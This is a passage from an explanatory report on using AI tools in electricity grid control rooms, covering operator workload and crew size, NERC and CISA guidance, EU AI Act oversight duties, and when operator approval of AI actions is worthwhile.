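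An operator working a shift alone has no colleague to agree with. The AI assistant might take the colleague's place, but it would then be giving a second opinion on its own proposal. Choi and colleagues suggest that AI for grids should have to pass the operators' certification exam, along with tests for specific jobs and perhaps independent audits. These requirements would help guard against bad software, but they would not show whether one tired person could supervise an AI that met them, because that depends on how the two work together.

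### Final input and freed attention

A November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations from NERC, the reliability body, gives the operator final input on actions that AI generates. For a slow overload, this could mean approving each remedy, but for a voltage collapse it can only mean setting limits beforehand. A company that adopts NERC's principle still has to decide which meaning applies to each kind of event.

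NERC also warns that when AI takes over part of an operator's work, new distractions can absorb the attention it frees. A new tool brings its own windows, messages and explanations, so operators may not spend the time it saves watching the grid. Choi and colleagues report that operators already manage eight monitors on average, besides the large displays on the wall.

A company can also lose the attention an AI tool frees up by cutting the crew. Suppose two operators are each busy for half of every hour, and the tool reduces that to a quarter. One operator could then do all the work and be busy for half the hour, as before, but would have no colleague to catch a mistake, take over during a break or answer the phone in an emergency. To benefit from the freed attention, the company would have to keep both operators and give them useful work, such as checking a sample of the AI's decisions or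 practising manual control.

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said that a more volatile grid needs more active balancing, and they regarded automation as essential. But they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because they had previously dealt with too many tools and with outdated systems.

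Fifteen people are too few to represent the whole profession, and a questionnaire measures attitudes, not how well people supervise AI. Still, the answers fit what happened at Swissgrid, where operators did not use a tool that the company thought valuable because they were sceptical and short of time. Operators who have seen several new tools add to their work have good reason to ask what the next one will replace, so their reluctance should not be treated only as resistance to change.

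*Being in Control*, a 2025 thesis by Svensson, describes how the volatile grid has moved operators from monitoring to acting, and how further automation is likely to make their work passive again and so cause trouble when a system fails. A company may therefore introduce AI because its operators are too busy and find a few years later that they have too little to do. The crew and training it chose for the first problem may not suit the second.

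### What laws and guidance require

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running the electricity supply. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The operating company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

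These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Most systems already in use by that date will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to install tools early, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

It is unclear which grid tools the Act covers. Picault and Goubet read it as requiring human oversight of their grid studies, but an assistant that helps engineers plan the network may not count as a safety component. A system that disconnects customers to protect the grid almost certainly would count as one. GridOptions falls in between because it only gives advice, but that advice is meant to prevent overloads. Swissgrid's Optimizer is outside the EU.

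The Act requires a stop button or something similar that halts the AI in a safe state. On a grid, halting the AI is safe only if simpler automation takes over at once. The Act sets no minimum crew. It does require two people to confirm a match made by certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, so legislators could have required a second person for grids too, but they did not.

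American companies have guidance instead of a comparable law. In December 2025 the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to consider whether they need AI for the job, to keep people involved in important decisions and to have a way to run the equipment if the AI fails. They warn that operators who rely on AI may lose manual skills, and they say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

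The assistants described above mostly fit this advice because they cannot send commands. Closed-loop systems can, so they need more care. The principles are voluntary and, like the AI Act, leave each company to work out how many staff it needs to keep a person meaningfully involved. A company could have a trained operator, a written procedure and a working stop button, and still give that operator more decisions than anyone could check.

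### The case for more autonomy

Human approval takes operators' time, and the demands on them are growing. NREL counts 25 grid emergencies at the highest alert level in North America in 2023, up from 6 in 2017. Operators must also follow 1,926 pages of NERC standards, plus regional and company rules. Keeping every decision with them would preserve their authority but could leave them too busy to decide well.

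Even when operators have time to approve each action, their approval becomes less useful as the AI improves. Suppose software proposes 10,000 actions and 10 are wrong. An operator who catches half of the wrong actions but also rejects 1 per cent of the good ones will stop 5 wrong actions and about 100 good ones. Approval is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong action does at least 20 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If better software gets only one action in 10,000 wrong and the operator's error rates stay the same, that figure rises to 200 times.

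Swissgrid's choice looks reasonable for buying balancing energy, because few mistakes there are likely to be 200 times worse than a missed bargain. But a single mistake in switching a major line could black out a region, so human approval would still be worthwhile if there is time for it. The harm a mistake can do is therefore a better guide to whether approval is needed than the AI's average accuracy. It also matters whether the action is easy to reverse and whether another layer of control would correct it. By these standards, a company could reasonably let software switch voltage-control equipment within fixed limits long before it let software rearrange the main grid without approval.

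HADREC, a trained agent for emergency grid control, could disconnect thousands of customers, but its decisions would be useless if they had to wait for an operator's approval. The realistic alternative is a relay with fixed rules, and operators do not approve its actions either. Engineers can read a relay's rules in advance, but they can learn what a trained agent will do only by testing it on many simulated faults. A possible compromise is to let the agent choose how many customers to disconnect, up to a limit, and have the conventional relay act if the voltage has not recovered in time.

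Before giving any of these systems more authority, a company can run it alongside its operators, recording the commands it would have sent but not sending them. If decisions were independent, about 3,000 in a row without a serious error would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that such errors occur less than once in 1,000 decisions. A system making 12 decisions an hour would reach 3,000 in about ten and a half days, but decisions made minutes apart are far from independent, and that period may not include a single storm. The comparison should therefore run for at least a year and include simulated emergencies. The operators would also have to make their own decisions before seeing the software's, which would keep them in practice during the trial.
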